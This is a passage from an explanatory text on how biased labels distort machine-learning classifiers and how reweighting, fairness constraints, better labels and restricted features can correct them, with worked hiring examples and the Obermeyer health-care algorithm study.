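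Wrong probabilities do harm when an employer uses them to rank applicants. After reweighting, the 500 experienced men score 80 percent and the equally good women score 67 percent, so an employer who filled 500 places by highest score would hire all of these men and none of the women.

The same method also restores the probabilities when deserving women are missing from the file instead of marked as rejected. Suppose 80 percent of them are missing, so the file has 80 accepted and 100 rejected women with experience, and 20 accepted and 400 rejected without. Ordinary training would again reject every woman. Giving each accepted woman a weight of 5 brings the odds back to exactly 4 with experience and 1/4 without.

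Ordinary training can withstand more missing records than flipped labels. In this example, the resulting classifier rejects all women when managers flip more than 37.5 percent of women's positive labels, or when more than 75 percent of the women with positive labels are missing from the data. A flipped label does more damage because it removes a positive example and adds a negative one.

Kamiran and Calders's weights are less effective against flipped labels because they move both groups to the overall base rate, which the women's biased labels make too low. When half of the deserving women are rejected, these weights give experienced women odds of 1.2, just enough for acceptance. When 70 percent are rejected, the odds fall to 0.86, and the classifier rejects all women. Blum and Stangl's weight would give odds of 1.79.

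Sharma and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error of a classifier trained with Kamiran and Calders's weights when records are missing from the training data. Even with unlimited data and equal numbers in every combination of group and label, the bound is 16 times the lowest possible error, so it doesn't prove that the weights recover the most accurate classifier.

### Which fairness checks does the best classifier pass?

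A developer can also leave the data unweighted and look for the most accurate classifier that satisfies a fairness criterion. Jiang and Nachum's algorithm serves the same goal by adjusting weights. Since the fair labels are unknown, the developer has to check the criterion on the recorded labels, and will rule out the best classifier if it fails that check.

In the example with flipped labels, the best classifier accepts the following people:

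| Recorded label | Men accepted | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 400 of 500 (80%) | 200 of 250 (80%) |
| Negative | 100 of 500 (20%) | 300 of 750 (40%) |
| All | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

The classifier satisfies equal opportunity, since it accepts 80 percent of the people with a positive label in each group. The managers rejected deserving women at random, so the 250 they accepted are typical of all 500 deserving women. In this model, any classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on the recorded labels also satisfies it on the fair labels, as Sharma and Deshpande (2024) proved in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* This gives some support to Jiang and Nachum's use of recorded labels for equal opportunity.

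The best classifier fails equalized odds, which also requires equal rates of acceptance among people with a negative label. It accepts 40 percent of the women with a negative label, but only 20 percent of the men. Of the 300 women it accepts from this group, 200 deserved an offer, so the higher rate doesn't show that it is too lenient towards women. A developer who insisted on equalized odds would have to reject the best classifier because it corrects the managers' mistakes.

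Training recovers the best classifier only if that classifier passes the check and makes fewer errors on the recorded labels than any other classifier that passes.

| Classifier | Errors on recorded labels | Satisfies equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only experienced men | 450 | No |
| Accepts everyone with experience | 550 | Yes |
| Rejects everyone | 750 | Yes |
| Accepts everyone | 1,250 | Yes |

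A classifier can avoid 100 errors by rejecting all women, but the criterion then requires it to reject all men too, which adds 300 errors on the men's correct labels.

Requiring demographic parity can fail to give the most accurate classifier because missing records change the mix of people in the data. In Blum and Stangl's example, there is no noise and half of each group deserves a positive label, but half of the deserving people in the disadvantaged group are missing from the data. The best classifier accepts a third of that group's remaining members and half of the other group. To equalize these rates, a classifier would have to accept undeserving people or reject deserving ones.

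Weighting the data until the groups have equal base rates avoids this problem. It corrects for the missing people, and the classifier can then accept different shares of the remaining people in each group.

Demographic parity recovers the best classifier in the hiring example when labels flip, although Blum and Stangl write that it has similar limitations in that setting. The best classifier accepts half of each group, and it still satisfies demographic parity after labels flip because nobody is removed from the data. It also makes fewer errors than any other classifier that satisfies demographic parity. Sharma and Deshpande give general conditions for recovery with demographic parity, which match those for equal opportunity when labels flip and nobody is missing. But their conditions also imply recovery in Blum and Stangl's example of missing people, where the best classifier violates demographic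 parity, so they can't be correct as stated for missing records.

### How much bias can equal opportunity correct?

Let g be the disadvantaged group's share of the population. Let s and t be the shares of its fair positives and fair negatives that remain in the data, and u the share of the remaining positives whose labels flip. Blum and Stangl prove that training with equal opportunity recovers the best classifier, given enough data, if:

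(1 − g)(1 − 2η) + g × ((1 − η)(1 − 2u)s − ηt) > 0

(1 − g)(1 − 2η) + g × ((1 − η)t − η(1 − 2u)s) > 0

The first condition means that the best classifier makes fewer errors on the biased data than rejecting everyone, and the second that it makes fewer than accepting everyone. Blum and Stangl show that for any classifier satisfying equal opportunity, there is another that makes no more errors and departs from the best rule in a single direction, either too strict or too lenient, by the same amount in both groups. The number of errors changes linearly with that amount, so it is lowest either for the best classifier or for one that accepts or rejects everyone. The two comparisons are therefore enough.

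In the hiring example, g and u are 0.5, η is 0.2, and s and t are 1. The left-hand sides are 0.2 and 0.7, so both conditions hold. The first would fail if the managers rejected 75 percent or more of the deserving women. If women made up only a third of applicants, the men's correct labels would carry more weight, and recovery would be possible unless every positive label flipped.

More generally, both conditions hold for any amount of bias short of total if the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the population and η is below 1/4, or if the group is at most a quarter of the population and η is below 1/3. When the only bias is missing positives, the group can be as large as half the population with η below 1/3, and equalized odds works under the same condition as equal opportunity.

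Reweighting to the advantaged group's base rate needs no such limits if the data has only missing positives or only flipped labels, but it can fail when both are present. Suppose 100 of 400 women deserve a job, and the features identify them perfectly. Two-thirds of the undeserving women are missing from the data, and managers have rejected half of the deserving ones. The data then has 50 accepted and 150 rejected women, an acceptance rate of 25 percent. If men's rate is also 25 percent, the weight is 1 and reweighting changes nothing.

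But among the women who deserve a job, 50 have a positive label and 50 have a negative one. On these labels, a learning algorithm would make as many errors by rejecting all the women as by accepting only those who deserve a job. If the labels were slightly more biased, it would reject all the women. Training with an equal opportunity constraint still recovers the best classifier.

These results assume unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) simulated the case of missing positives in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, using a logistic regression trained to satisfy equalized odds. The disadvantaged group made up a fifth of the population, and η was high, at 0.4. They measured how often the trained classifier and the best one made the same decision, averaged over different amounts of missing data.

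| Training cases | Same decision as the best classifier |
|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

With 3,000 cases, ordinary logistic regression did better than the constrained version when 20 percent or less of the disadvantaged group's positives were missing. Akpinar and colleagues therefore doubt that the theorem is much use in the many applications where datasets are small and bias is mild. Their model had only seven parameters, and they expect more complex models to need even more data.

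### When some applicants are borderline

In Blum and Stangl's model, every applicant has one of two chances, such as 80 or 20 percent. Sharma and Deshpande let η vary between people up to a limit δ below one half, so strong applicants can have any chance from 1 − δ upwards and weak ones any chance up to δ. They prove that the two conditions above, with δ in place of η, are still sufficient for recovery with equal opportunity. The groups must still have equal base rates, and the best classifier must satisfy equal opportunity on the fair labels.

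The proof uses the fact that this kind of bias changes the chances of people in the disadvantaged group without changing how those people rank against each other. The most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity is therefore equivalent to a cut-off on the fair chances in each group. Because nobody has a fair chance between δ and 1 − δ, every cut-off in that range gives the same decisions. The two conditions ensure that both groups' cut-offs fall in that range.

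Real applicants can have any chance, including 50 percent, so a small error in the cut-off or in reweighting leads to wrong decisions. Suppose both groups have a fair base rate of 20 percent, and managers reject half of the deserving women. A woman with a fair chance of 60 percent then has a recorded chance of 30 percent. Blum and Stangl's weight of 2.25 raises this to 49 percent, just below the 50 percent cut-off, so the classifier rejects a woman it should accept.

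To cover such cases, Sharma and Deshpande consider a classifier that can leave a decision to a human. Each abstention adds δ to the loss and each error adds 1, so the best policy is to abstain when the fair chance is between δ and 1 − δ. If this policy satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides, and the same two conditions hold, then training with equal opportunity on the biased data gives the same decisions in those cases. With δ at 0.2, the guarantee covers applicants whose fair chance is at most 20 percent or at least 80 percent.

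Another of their theorems covers developers who must choose from a limited family of classifiers, such as simple scoring rules. It requires the family's best classifier to remain the best after any small change of a certain kind to people's chances, with the size of the change limited by a number ε. If no records are missing, the theorem holds as long as managers flip no more than ε/g of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, where g is the group's share of applicants. If ε is 0.05 and women are a fifth of applicants, managers can flip the labels of up to a quarter of the deserving women. The original theorem allows much more bias, but this one applies to data of any shape.

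Sharma and Deshpande show that biases from repeated rounds of selection can combine into a single, larger bias. In the hiring example, suppose a second review rejected half of the deserving women who had passed the first. Then 75 percent of all deserving women would have a negative label, and training with equal opportunity would no longer be sure to recover the best classifier.

### When base rates differ

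Suppose 800 of the 1,000 men have experience, but still only 500 of the women do. The unbiased panel would accept 680 men. The most accurate classifier would accept 640 of those men, or 94 percent, but only 80 percent of the women the panel would accept. This classifier therefore violates equal opportunity even on the fair labels, so a developer who enforces equal opportunity can't recover it. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) likewise notes that the most accurate classifier may violate fairness constraints even when the true distribution is known.

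Akpinar and colleagues measured the damage with equalized odds. In one setting, the best classifier accepted 80 percent of the majority and 50 percent of the minority, and 40 percent of the minority's positives were missing. The trained classifier agreed with the best one on only 42 percent of minority cases, below the 50 percent expected from coin tosses.

Reweighting tolerates more error in the hiring example. If 680 of the 1,000 men were accepted, women's positive labels would get a weight of 6.4 instead of 3, but the decisions would still be right, because any weight between 1.5 and 9 works. If all the men had experience, the weight would be 12, and the classifier would wrongly accept the inexperienced women. The range of acceptable weights is this wide only because the example has no borderline applicants.

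A developer who has some unbiased data doesn't need to assume equal base rates. Diana and Tolbert (2023), in *Correcting Underrepresentation and Intersectional Bias for Classification*, use a small unbiased sample to estimate each group's fair base rate, then weight its positive cases in the larger, biased dataset:

weight = fair odds for the group / recorded odds for the group

If the sample showed that 40 percent of women deserved a job and the file recorded 25 percent, the weight would be (2/3) / (1/3) = 2, regardless of the rate for men. Diana and Tolbert suggest that such a sample could come from a period of open admissions, like the one in the 1970s when the City University of New York admitted students it would normally have rejected.

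They prove that a classifier's weighted error on the biased data comes close to its true error if both datasets are large enough. Halving the permitted gap between the two errors takes about four times as much data. The theorem assumes that positive cases are missing and all the labels in the file are right. If labels have flipped instead, the same weight can still give the right decisions, as in the hiring example, but not the right probabilities.

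Their method also handles people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. It multiplies the groups' weights together and adjusts for the overall share of positives that remain in the data. The developer therefore estimates one rate per group and one for the population, instead of a separate rate for every combination of groups. This works if group memberships are independent of one another, both overall and among people with positive labels. Diana and Tolbert acknowledge that this independence may not hold in real data.

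### When bias depends on a person's features

Managers may be harsher towards some women than others. Suppose they again wrongly reject 250 women, but all 250 have experience. The file then shows 150 of the 500 experienced women and 100 of the 500 inexperienced ones as accepted. The best classifier accepts 60 percent of the women with a positive label and 80 percent of the men with one, so it fails equal opportunity on the recorded labels. Reweighting still works, because giving women's positive labels a weight of 3 raises the odds of a positive label above 1 for experienced women (1.29) but leaves them below 1 for inexperienced women (0.75).

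With 300 wrongful rejections, the managers would have accepted 100 women from each group of 500. Experienced and inexperienced women would have identical records, and no weight based only on sex and label could separate them.

A developer who knew how the managers' bias varied could use different weights. *PUe* (2026) develops this approach for data in which some positives are labelled and everyone else is unlabelled. A hiring file fits this description if "rejected" is treated as "unknown". The method weights each recorded positive by the inverse of its chance of being recorded. It estimates that chance from the person's features, so the accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the estimate. With 300 wrongful rejections, a deserving woman with experience had a 25 percent chance of a positive label, so each of the 100 recorded acceptances would count as four. Subtracting the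 extra 300 from the 400 rejections leaves 100, which restores the panel's 400 acceptances and 100 rejections.

Even a correct model of the bias can't identify the people whom managers treated unfairly. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) allows the chance of a flip to depend on a person's features and true label. It explains that someone who knew which labels had flipped could reverse them, but in practice one can only estimate the probability that each label is wrong. In the original hiring example, that probability is two-thirds for each of the 300 experienced women whom the managers rejected. A developer can recover the best classifier for future applicants without finding out which 200 of these women should have received an offer.

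## How can anyone tell how the recorded labels are biased?

Every correction described so far depends on a claim about how the bias arose. A developer may believe that managers rejected deserving women at random, that records of accepted women went missing, or that men and women would be accepted at the same rate in a fair world. The developer can seldom tell from the recorded labels which claim is true, because different combinations of real differences between the groups, label bias and selection bias can produce identical data.

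Favier and colleagues give an invented file of 180 people that illustrates this. As before, the outcome can represent a hiring decision.

| Highest degree | Men accepted | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 10 of 30 (33%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| Master's | 20 of 30 (67%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| Doctorate | 20 of 30 (67%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| All | 50 of 90 (56%) | 40 of 90 (44%) |

At least four explanations match every row. The table below gives the chance of a positive fair label under each explanation for people with a bachelor's degree, a master's and a doctorate, in that order.

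| Explanation | Men's fair chances (%) | Women's fair chances (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are right and the groups differ | 33, 67, 67 | 33, 33, 67 |
| Managers rejected a sixth of deserving men and a third of deserving women | 40, 80, 80 | 50, 50, 100 |
| Managers accepted a third of undeserving men and a sixth of undeserving women | 0, 50, 50 | 20, 20, 60 |
| The labels are right, but 36 percent of accepted women are missing | 33, 67, 67 | 44, 44, 76 |

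The fair chance of acceptance for a woman with a master's degree is 20, 33, 44 or 50 percent, depending on which explanation is true. The right correction also depends on the explanation, and could be to do nothing, to raise both groups' chances, to lower both groups' chances, or to give each accepted woman a weight of 1.56. All four explanations fit the file perfectly, so more data of the same kind would not show which one is true.

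### What the records can rule out

The records can still rule out some explanations. Favier and colleagues work out what the records must look like under each combination of a fair-world assumption (equal base rates or equal chances) and a type of bias (random flips or random omissions).

Label bias with equal base rates leaves a trace because random flips limit how certain an outcome can be. If managers reject a tenth of deserving women at random, no set of women, however strong, can have an acceptance rate above 90 percent. The highest acceptance rate within a group therefore limits how many acceptances the flips can have removed, and the highest rejection rate limits how many they can have added. Together they give a range for each group's fair base rate:

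lowest possible rate = 1 − (group's rejection rate / highest rejection rate for any set of features)

highest possible rate = group's acceptance rate / highest acceptance rate for any set of features

If the two groups' ranges of possible true base rates overlap, label flips could have produced the file even if the true base rates were equal. In the 180-person file, the range is 1/3 to 5/6 for men and 1/6 to 2/3 for women, so any shared base rate from 1/3 to 2/3 is possible.

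The 100-person file described earlier, in which the employer accepted 45 of 63 men and 10 of 37 women, fails this test. The employer accepted every man with a doctorate and no man with only a bachelor's degree. Random flips would have left exceptions, so the men's labels must all be right and the fair base rate must be 45/63, or 71 percent. For women, the fair base rate can only be between 27 and 41 percent, mainly because the employer accepted none of the 20 women with a bachelor's degree. This reasoning assumes that flips are not so common that a recorded acceptance is evidence that the person should have been rejected. It also treats the rates in a small table as exact, which is why Favier and colleagues call this explanation improbable rather than impossible.

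When labels are flipped at random within each group, the recorded chance of acceptance is a linear function of the fair chance. So if men and women with the same degree have equal fair chances, the women's recorded chances must be a linear function of the men's. The 100-person file meets this condition, because women's acceptance rate is two-thirds of men's at every degree. The 180-person file doesn't, because men with a master's and men with a doctorate have the same acceptance rate, while the rates for women with those degrees are 33 and 67 percent.

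If men and women have equal chances and selection bias distorts the labels, women's recorded odds of acceptance must be a fixed multiple of men's. The 100-person file does not fit this pattern either. If every man with a doctorate deserves acceptance, equal chances mean that every woman with one does too, so missing records cannot explain why a third of these women are listed as rejected.

| Fair world | Bias | Condition on the records | 100-person file | 180-person file |
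|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal base rates | Label | The groups' ranges overlap | Fails | Passes |
| Equal base rates | Selection | None | Passes | Passes |
| Equal chances | Label | Recorded chances lie on a straight line | Passes | Fails |
| Equal chances | Selection | Recorded odds are in a fixed ratio | Fails | Fails |

Reweighing assumes that the groups have equal base rates and that the data has selection bias. Any dataset in which both groups have some acceptances and some rejections is consistent with this assumption, so a developer who uses reweighing can never learn from the data that the assumption is wrong.

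Even when a file passes a test, several versions of the bias usually remain possible. Label bias with equal base rates has five unknowns (two flip rates for each group and the fair base rate), but the groups' recorded base rates supply only two equations. For selection bias, the file shows only the ratio between the groups' odds of acceptance. In the 100-person file, men's odds are 6.75 times women's, which could mean that 85 percent of accepted women are missing, that 85 percent of rejected men are missing, or that smaller shares of both are missing.

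The tests also require the exact probability of acceptance for each kind of person, which can only be estimated from real data. Favier and colleagues consider the strict conditions unrealistic and suggest a looser check for the equal-chances cases. A developer would train a model, switch the recorded sex of each person, and compare the model's scores before and after the switch. A straight-line relation between the scores would point to label bias, while a straight-line relation between their odds would point to selection bias. How well this works on real data is still unknown.

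### A profile of the data

Ceccon and colleagues take a more statistical approach. They found that altered labels do more damage than people missing from the data, both in the income data described earlier and in most of their other datasets. The figures below are equal opportunity gaps on unaltered test data.

| Data and sensitive attribute | Original training data | Disadvantaged group removed | All its positive labels flipped |
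|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| German credit, age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Local crime rates, ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Reoffending, ethnicity | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The reoffending data is the exception, probably because its other features reveal little about ethnicity. Ceccon and colleagues also flipped a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, then compared training with and without that group. The gap was smaller without it in six of eight comparisons, though most of the differences were within the variation between runs. Collecting more records about a disadvantaged group may therefore help little if the new labels are biased too.

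The *Data Bias Profile* was proposed because the type of bias matters so much. It is a short set of measurements that a developer could publish with a dataset, partly to meet documentation duties under the EU's AI Act. It reports three things that can be measured without fair labels: the difference in size between the groups, how well the other features predict the sensitive attribute, and a measure of label bias called *separation difference*.

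Separation difference compares how well a classifier ranks people in each group. If the records list many deserving women as rejected, accepted and rejected women will look alike, and a classifier will find them hard to tell apart:

separation difference = ½ × (A + B)

A = chance of ranking an accepted man above a rejected man − chance of ranking an accepted woman above a rejected woman

B = chance of ranking an accepted man above a rejected woman − chance of ranking an accepted woman above a rejected man

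When Ceccon and colleagues flipped more labels, the measure rose on nearly every dataset, but it hardly changed when they removed people or added proxies. On the reoffending data, it barely changed with flipped labels either.

However, a real difference between groups can also raise the separation difference. In the earlier hiring example, 800 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women have experience, and every label is right. A classifier that ranks people by experience alone has a separation difference of 0.07, counting ties as half. If instead 500 of each sex have experience and managers reject half of the deserving women, the same classifier has a separation difference of zero, because A and B cancel out. It rises to 0.19 only if the classifier can also distinguish men from women. Ceccon and colleagues offer no threshold for too much bias, and concede that it may be impossible to distinguish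 biased data from accurate data about groups that differ. The profile is more useful for deciding which datasets to investigate than for choosing a correction.

### Comparing the label with a better measure

Evidence from outside the labels can reveal bias that can't be detected from the labels alone. The best-known case is the American health-care algorithm that used the cost of care to measure illness. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' medical records, which outsiders rarely get.

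Health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for programs that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year from insurance claims, without using race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients.

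The algorithm looked fair when its scores were checked against cost, its own label. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But when the researchers compared illness instead, Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

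Both results are possible because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors and discrimination by doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

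They then trained three new models in the same way but with different labels. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent.

| Label | Black patients among them | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

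Changing the label almost doubled the share of patients who were Black. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding ill ones, so its accuracy depends on whether the program is meant for expensive patients or ill ones.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The model still didn't use race. Unlike massaging or reweighing, changing the label didn't require assuming that Black and white patients were equally ill. That assumption would have been wrong, because the Black patients in the study averaged 1.9 active conditions and the white patients 1.2.

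Doctors' judgment corrected the bias much less than selecting patients by predicted chronic conditions would have. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent if the program had picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised their share to 26.9 percent.

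### When the better measure is missing for some people

Illness is a better label than cost, but it can be biased too. A chronic condition appears in the records only if a doctor diagnoses it, and patients who see doctors less often have fewer chances of a diagnosis. If Black patients saw doctors less often than other patients did, the study understated the difference in illness.

Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcome anyone observes. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and an employer sees how well someone performs only if it hires them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart attacks and related conditions from electrocardiograms, points out that who gets tested depends on the patient's characteristics, the doctor's judgment and the resources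 available. Evaluating a model only on tested patients can therefore misrepresent how it would perform on everyone.

Suppose doctors test 200 of 1,000 women and find that 60 are ill. The base rate among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 6 percent, if none of the other 800 is ill, to 86 percent, if all are. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how doctors chose whom to test, or testing some of the other 800. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what researchers can still learn from such data about the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

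### Estimating the bias from a small sample

A developer who can't get better labels for everyone may be able to get them for a few hundred people. For example, an independent panel could reassess a random sample of past applicants. The developer could then compare the panel's decisions with the managers' to estimate how often managers wrongly rejected or accepted people in each group.

*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues) offers a way to use such estimates. The developer describes the bias in ProbLog, a programming language for rules that hold with a given probability. For example, the developer might write a rule that a loan officer turns down 21 percent of the applicants from poor neighbourhoods who could repay. A neural network predicts each person's fair label, and the program uses that to predict the recorded label. For simple label bias, it does this with the straight-line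 formula given earlier, with separate flip rates for each group. Training adjusts the network until the program's predictions fit the recorded labels. The developer then discards the program and uses the network's predictions of the fair labels. Other rules can describe biased features, or several biases at once.

The flip rates have to come from outside the biased records. If the network and the flip rates are learned together, many combinations fit equally well, as with the four explanations of the 180-person file. To estimate one flip rate to within ε with probability γ, a sufficient sample size is:

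n = ln(2 / (1 − γ)) / (2 × ε²)

Estimating a rate to within 10 percentage points with 95 percent probability takes about 184 people. To estimate how often managers rejected deserving women, the panel needs 184 women with a positive fair label. If 40 percent of female applicants deserve an offer, the panel would have to reassess about 460 of them to find that many. Halving the permitted error would require reassessing four times as many applicants.

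Adriaensen and colleagues compared *ProbLog4Fairness* with massaging and other corrections on simulated data, scoring all of them against the fair labels. With the right flip rates, it scored close to a network trained on the fair labels. Massaging also reduced the gap between groups but was less accurate. When the simulation included a real difference between groups, *ProbLog4Fairness* kept that difference, while massaging removed it along with the bias. In a test with a true flip rate of 30 percent, small errors in the assumed rate did little harm.

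They also tested their method on records of 856 students. The fair labels were exam results, and the recorded labels were predictions by people whom researchers had primed to be biased against boys. The method again predicted the fair labels better than massaging did, but not as well as a network trained on the fair labels. A simpler version, which assumed that nobody had wrongly predicted a pass, did better than the full one. This may be because only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed, too few for a good estimate of how often people wrongly predicted a pass.

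These comparisons favored *ProbLog4Fairness* because it used flip rates taken from the simulation or calculated from the fair labels, while massaging used only the biased records. The results show how much that information helps, but they are weaker evidence of how the method would do with a rough guess of the rates.

The developer also has to know which characteristics affected the labels. In a test on celebrity photographs, annotators had often mislabelled whether a person's mouth was open, and the errors were related to smiling, blurred images and high cheekbones. Correcting for all three worked much better than correcting for any one.

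### Limiting what the model can learn

Sometimes no better label exists, even for a sample. For instance, there may be no agreed measure of who would have been the best student. In such cases, Isley and colleagues keep the biased labels and restrict the features to give a model less opportunity to learn the bias.

Their *rubric embeddings* describe each applicant only by criteria that experts consider relevant. In the study of master's applications described earlier, the researchers worked with admissions staff to define 396 measures: 335 of academic performance, 39 of the letters of recommendation, 14 of the essays and 8 of work history. A language model then scored every application on each measure.

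As shown earlier, a model passes on less of the bias when its features reveal less about gender. Ordinary embeddings of the application text predicted gender with an AUC of 0.996. After the researchers replaced names, pronouns and other gendered words, the AUC was still 0.81. Changing these words should not change a grade in microeconomics or years of work experience, so it should hardly affect a score based on the rubric. In the tests, the difference in scores between the male and female versions of an application stayed close to zero however much bias the researchers added to the labels.

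At every level of added bias, the rubric model also admitted the class with the best gender balance and the highest average true score. One alternative scored both the male and the female version of each application and averaged the results, which guarantees equal treatment of the two versions. But it admitted fewer women, because averaging removed the ordinary model's higher scores for female versions. Those higher scores had probably made up for information missing from the embeddings.

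Extra information normally improves predictions, but Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel showed that extra features can reduce accuracy on the true labels when the training labels are biased. Isley and colleagues use this result to explain why leaving out information can improve predictions. If admissions officers judge applicants almost entirely on what the rubric covers, anything else in the text can help a model predict the bias but not the true score.

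That condition suited this experiment well. The true scores came from the same program whose staff had helped to write the rubric, and the added bias depended only on gender. If an employer's managers can't say what they look for, or disagree about it, the model may be much less accurate. Writing a good rubric also takes a lot of time and expertise, and someone has to decide which criteria are legitimate, as with explanatory attributes. In medicine, if group membership helps to predict a patient's risk, leaving it out can do harm.

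A rubric also doesn't prevent biased labels from distorting the weight of a legitimate criterion. Suppose women are more likely to have worked in public service and admissions officers mark women down. A model trained on those labels will give public service too little weight and underrate everyone who has done it, most of them women. This effect seems to have been small in the admissions data, since the share of women admitted stayed fairly stable even when the added bias was large.

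## How much accuracy is lost when predictions are scored against the recorded labels?

Few developers have a better label or an expert panel to check a classifier against, so most studies score predictions against the recorded labels. On this measure, closing the gap in predictions between groups usually lowers accuracy, because the recorded labels contain that gap. In the census income data, for example, the share of people with a positive label is 19.45 percentage points higher among men than among women. If a classifier gives both sexes positive predictions at the same rate, some of its predictions must differ from the recorded labels, and Kamiran and Calders calculated how many.

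### A classifier that copies every label

A classifier that reproduces every recorded label has 100 percent accuracy and the same gap between men's and women's acceptance rates as the labels. It can narrow the gap only by making errors, either accepting women whom the employer rejected or rejecting men whom the employer accepted. The opposite errors reduce accuracy and widen the gap, so the most accurate classifier for a given gap makes none of them.

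If the number of acceptances has to stay fixed, each extra woman accepted means one more man rejected. Let b and w be the disadvantaged and favoured groups' shares of the data. After M such swaps among d people:

loss of accuracy = 2M / d

reduction in gap = M / (b × w × d)

The second line is the formula for massaging's swaps, written with shares instead of numbers of people. Combining the two lines gives the trade-off:

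loss of accuracy = 2 × b × w × reduction in gap

In the census income data, 33 percent of people are women and 67 percent are men, so each point of gap removed lowers accuracy by 0.44 points. Removing the whole 19.45-point gap lowers accuracy by 8.6 points. This loss corresponds to the roughly 4,200 labels that massaging would change.

If the number of acceptances can vary, changing predictions only in the smaller group loses the least accuracy. The loss is that group's share of the data times the reduction in the gap, which is 6.4 points for the census data.

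In both cases, accuracy falls linearly as the gap between the groups narrows. With a fixed number of acceptances, the loss is largest when the groups are the same size, at half a point of accuracy per point of gap removed. If one group is a tenth of the data, the loss is 0.18 points per point of gap removed.

### A classifier that makes mistakes

Real classifiers get some labels wrong, so changing a prediction sometimes corrects an error. Suppose a classifier has accuracy a, and a developer closes its gap by changing randomly chosen predictions, from rejection to acceptance for women and the reverse for men. Each changed prediction was right with probability a, in which case the change adds an error. It was wrong with probability 1 − a, in which case the change removes one. On average, each change therefore adds a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1 errors, and the trade-off becomes:

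expected loss of accuracy = (2a − 1) × 2 × b × w × reduction in gap

A classifier that is right 86 percent of the time loses 72 percent as much accuracy from the correction as a perfect one would. One that is right half the time loses none, because it is already no better than chance. These figures assume that the classifier is equally reliable for everyone whose prediction might change, which is only roughly true in practice.

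### Why borderline cases cost less

Most classifiers also produce a score, which a developer can use to change the least certain predictions first. If a rejected woman has a probability p of a positive recorded label, accepting her adds an error with probability 1 − p and removes one with probability p. Accepting her therefore adds 1 − 2p errors on average, which is 0.02 when p is 49 percent and 0.9 when p is 5 percent.

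Suppose 1,000 rejected women have chances of a positive recorded label spread evenly between 40 and 50 percent, another 1,000 between 30 and 40, and another 1,000 between 20 and 30. Accepting the first thousand adds about 100 errors, the second 300 and the third 500. Closing the first part of a gap in acceptance rates therefore adds relatively few errors, but closing more of it adds errors faster because the developer has to change more certain predictions.

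The simplest way to do this is to set a separate cut-off score for each group. Kamiran and Calders plotted the resulting trade-off on the census income data for a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and naive Bayes. With all three, cut-offs kept considerably more accuracy than random changes. They regarded these curves as the best that pre-processing could realistically achieve, because cut-offs use each person's sex when making the decision and a classifier trained on corrected data doesn't have to.

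### The 2012 experiments

Kamiran and Calders measured how much accuracy their own corrections lost. They divided each dataset into ten parts, corrected nine, trained a classifier on those and tested it on the tenth, which they left uncorrected. They repeated this until every part had served as the test. They used each learning algorithm's default settings and did not tune anything to improve the results.

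On the census income data, preferential sampling reduced a decision tree's gap from 16.48 points to 3.32 and lowered its accuracy from 86.05 to 84.3 percent, a loss of 1.75 points. By the formula for random changes, the same reduction in the gap would lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. Random changes would still lower it by 3.1 points if the number of acceptances could vary. We would expect the actual loss to be smaller if the correction mostly affected borderline cases.

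The loss looks larger when compared with the tree's improvement over rejecting everyone. About 76 percent of people in the data have a negative label, so a classifier that rejected everyone would be 76 percent accurate and have no gap. The tree was 10 points more accurate than that before the correction, which removed about a sixth of the improvement.

Almost every combination of correction and learning algorithm gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the gap than deleting columns did. Kamiran and Calders tested deletion by removing the sex column, then the column most closely related to it, then the next, and recording the gap and accuracy each time. Reweighing kept accuracy high but left more of the gap. At gaps below 4 points, the best corrections did about as well as decision trees trained with a fairness criterion, and clearly better than an earlier method based on naive Bayes.

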